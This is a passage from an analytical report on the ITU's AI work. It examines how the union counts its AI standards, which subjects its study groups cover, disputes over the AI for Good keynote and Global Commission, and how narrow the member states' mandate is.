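Such a database can save work. An official preparing rules for medical chatbots can look for existing standards on health data before asking a committee to write a new one, and engineers in one body can see that another has already started on the same subject. But a standard's inclusion in the database doesn't show that it is good or that anybody follows it. To make the database more useful for governing AI and show which of its 800 entries matter, the ITU could record which laws, licences and public contracts cite each standard.

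### What the headline numbers count

The ITU often measures its AI work by the number of standards. It has cited over 180 published AI standards. In March 2026 it gave a total of over 470, but that figure covers "AI standards and related publications in development or published", so it includes unfinished drafts and documents that are not standards. If both figures refer to roughly the same time, fewer than 40 per cent of the items were published standards.

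An item in development may never become a Recommendation. A similar count in 2020 could have included the facial recognition draft that the study group later abandoned.

The total also grew by nearly 90 per cent in a year, from 250 in March 2025 (the sum of Lamanauskas's figures) to 470. Some of this increase is probably new work, but some may come from counting "related publications" as well as standards.

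The more important question is what the standards are about. The ITU's report to its Council describes the AI work of eight study groups, and since the ITU chose the examples, they should show the work it considers most important:

| Study group | Main examples in the ITU's report | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tools for using AI in 5G and in running networks | Networks |
| 5 | A standard for assessing AI's environmental impact | Environment |
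| 11 | AI tools for signalling and testing; a standard on monitoring machine learning | Networks, perhaps some safety |
| 12 | Predicting the quality of calls and speech | Networks |
| 13 | Balancing network traffic; communication between AI agents | Networks |
| 17 | Security threats, trust and identity for AI agents | Security |
| 20 | AI in cities | Cities |
| 21 | Image compression; AI in robots | Multimedia and robots |

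Only Study Group 17's examples are mainly about preventing harm. Study Group 11's monitoring standard might help a company notice that a model has started to fail, but the report gives no details. Four of the eight groups work mostly on networks. The ITU's radio sector gives similar examples, in which AI is used to monitor the spectrum, predict how radio waves travel and make broadcasts.

These highlights are not a random sample of the catalogue, so they cannot give an exact share. For instance, the summary of Study Group 21's work omits the group's benchmark for foundation models. But according to the same report, that group has produced more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. If all of these are published, one group that works mainly on multimedia accounts for most of the ITU's published AI standards. The ITU's large total is therefore poor evidence that it has much experience writing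 AI safety standards.

A telecoms agency can reasonably write standards for telecoms. A Recommendation that helps an operator use AI to balance traffic may cut the operator's energy use and prevent dropped calls. But officials are wrong when they cite the total number of AI Recommendations as a reason to trust the ITU with the safety of frontier models, because skill in compressing images does not carry over to detecting deception by a model.

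Even a count limited to safety standards would measure how many were written, not how widely they were used. One Recommendation that every large developer followed would matter more than a hundred that nobody read. In 2025 the ITU reviewed over 100 of its AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or close. The examples it gives of its criteria are strategic priority, potential for growth, risk, funding and resources. These don't include whether anybody had adopted the results, though the full list might.

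### The keynote and the commission

In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote at AI for Good criticising the idea that AI can solve social problems. She said organisers asked her about two hours beforehand to remove references to Palestine and Israel, replace the word "genocide" with "war crimes", and drop a slide accusing Meta of using pirated material to train its models. She gave an edited version of the talk. The ITU responded that speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society, but did not say whether its staff had asked for the changes.

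If Birhane's account is right, the ITU limited what an invited critic could say about both a government and a company. That matters for AI safety because useful criticism will often name a particular developer. The episode does not show that a sponsor interfered. Meta is not in the ITU's list of cash contributors for 2025, and a UN agency has its own diplomatic reasons to be nervous about a speech on Gaza.

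The second dispute is about the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met at the 2026 summit. Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it, and the ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. Stokel-Walker reported that it has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but that the American and Chinese governments are absent.

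Civil society groups and academics are missing too. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed it, argued that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the summit had spent the week listening to industry's idea of "good". His organisation planned a rival event called "Not AI for Good".

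The summit was more open than the commission. Civil society groups attended, and those with UN accreditation in Geneva could claim two free passes each. But attending did not give them the commissioners' say in what AI for Good will promote. The ITU could easily add a few researchers and rights groups to the commission, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving them out.

Amazon (through its cloud business), Microsoft and ZTE, three of the four companies that Stokel-Walker names, also sponsored the 2025 summit. Their payments of 75,000 to 180,000 francs are tiny for companies of this size and do not show that they bought their seats. Many of the commissioners' companies have a more ordinary conflict of interest, because they sell AI, or the chips and computing it needs, and would profit if more people used it.

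That conflict matters less for the commission's actual job, which is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. The ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which it and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker notes that after 15 years of the Broadband Commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's population was still offline.

The comparison is harsher than it needs to be. Most of the world was offline in 2010, and internet use grew enormously during those years. However, cheaper phones and competition between operators would have brought many people online anyway, so the total does not measure how much the commission added. The more useful lesson is that the commission urged governments to expand broadband, which suited its corporate members because phone companies wanted more customers. A commission on AI access would have the same advantage,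 but asking its members to delay a profitable model until they had tested it properly would go against their commercial interests.

### What the member states have authorised

Staff and sponsors can shape a summit, but the member states decide what the ITU may work on. In 2022 they passed their first resolution specifically on AI, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. That resolution, ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, is narrow and does not mention AI safety. In it, the states told the union to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to foster the networks that AI needs. They also directed the secretary-general to focus on using AI to make telecoms more efficient, and endorsed AI for Good as a way to find beneficial uses of AI.

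The standardization assembly went slightly further two years later. ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) refers to robust technical standards and to the "trustworthiness" of AI-enabled telecoms, and asks study groups to keep working on subjects including reliability, security and assessment procedures. But it too is about applying AI to telecoms. The word "safe" appears only in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution it cites.

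Some members wanted more, though their proposal was still limited to telecoms. APT's *New Res (AI)* gives the title of this joint Asia-Pacific proposal for a resolution on the standardization sector's work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". The proposal's main contact worked for China Telecom, and the other contacts came from India, Malaysia and Iran. The title is so similar to Resolution 101's that the proposal may have been an early version of that resolution, in which case the negotiators removed "safety" from the title.

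The ITU has written standards that go beyond its narrow mandate. For example, its foundation-model benchmark covers general abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, which are not specific to phone networks. A study group can interpret its instructions broadly as long as no government objects. But at least one powerful government would have reason to object to a Recommendation that restricted frontier models, and it could argue that the member states had never asked the ITU to do this.

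The Doha conference of November 2026 gave member states a chance to widen the mandate. Earlier that year the RCC, a regional organisation that includes Russia, had considered proposals for the conference about the opportunities and risks of AI (RCC (2026)). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal results.

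According to IT-Online, the agreed priorities include "promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", developing AI standards for more efficient and resilient communications, and helping developing countries with AI skills. "Secure" is a useful addition if it leads to standards that protect AI systems from attackers. It does not obviously cover harm that a model causes without an attacker, and the announced priorities do not give the ITU power to test models or set limits on them.

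The exact wording of the Final Acts could still matter. On 28 November, CircleID reported that only authorised ITU users could open the provisional version, so the public had to rely on the closing announcement. A sentence asking study groups to work on AI safety in general would be a significant change, but it would be odd for the ITU to omit it from its own summary.

### AI for Good and the four tasks of governing

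AI for Good does very little of what governing requires. Its workshops and focus groups can suggest subjects for rules, but it does not set them. It encourages people to follow standards through training and publicity, but it offers no reward that a frontier developer needs and imposes no penalty for ignoring standards. It does not check whether companies comply. If an AI company spoke at the summit and released a dangerous model the following week, the organisers could do little more than withdraw its next invitation.

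Defenders can fairly reply that the ITU set up AI for Good to bring people together, spread useful technology and train those who would otherwise have no part in AI, not to regulate anybody. The member states seem to want this, since the ITU Council called for more AI activities and more training in 2025 (ITU).

Some of AI for Good's results are concrete. The ITU has worked with other UN bodies on maps of 33 countries, using AI to identify where people lack mobile coverage and would miss a flood or storm warning on their phones. It has trained regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use the mapping tool. The ITU and the UN's food agency are also developing an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. Farmers and families on flood plains have good reason to value these projects, which use AI to make people safer but do not address the safety of AI itself.

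Training can help with AI safety more directly. In October 2025 the ITU began a course on AI governance in Geneva with participants from 33 countries, each of whom helps draft a five-year plan for governing AI in their own country. A Japanese-funded project trained 253 people from 16 countries on AI technology and standards. Many governments lack officials who can read a draft standard and notice what is missing. A few more such officials would be useful in the study groups and in any future treaty body, provided the courses teach people to question standards as well as apply them.

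The ITU also helps to run two newer UN bodies with UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which warned in July 2026 that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments met just before the summit and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Neither body can bind a developer, but a government that wants rules needs allies, and the July gathering in Geneva is a convenient place to look for them.

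This defence works only if the ITU describes the programme in the same modest terms. In its press release at the end of the 2026 summit, the ITU quoted Bogdan-Martin as calling international cooperation "our most powerful tool" for solving the challenges of AI governance, innovation and digital development. A summit that trains officials and introduces governments to one another can reasonably claim to support governance. Its success in doing so would be easier to judge if the ITU published, for each focus group it has started, which Recommendation followed and who uses it.
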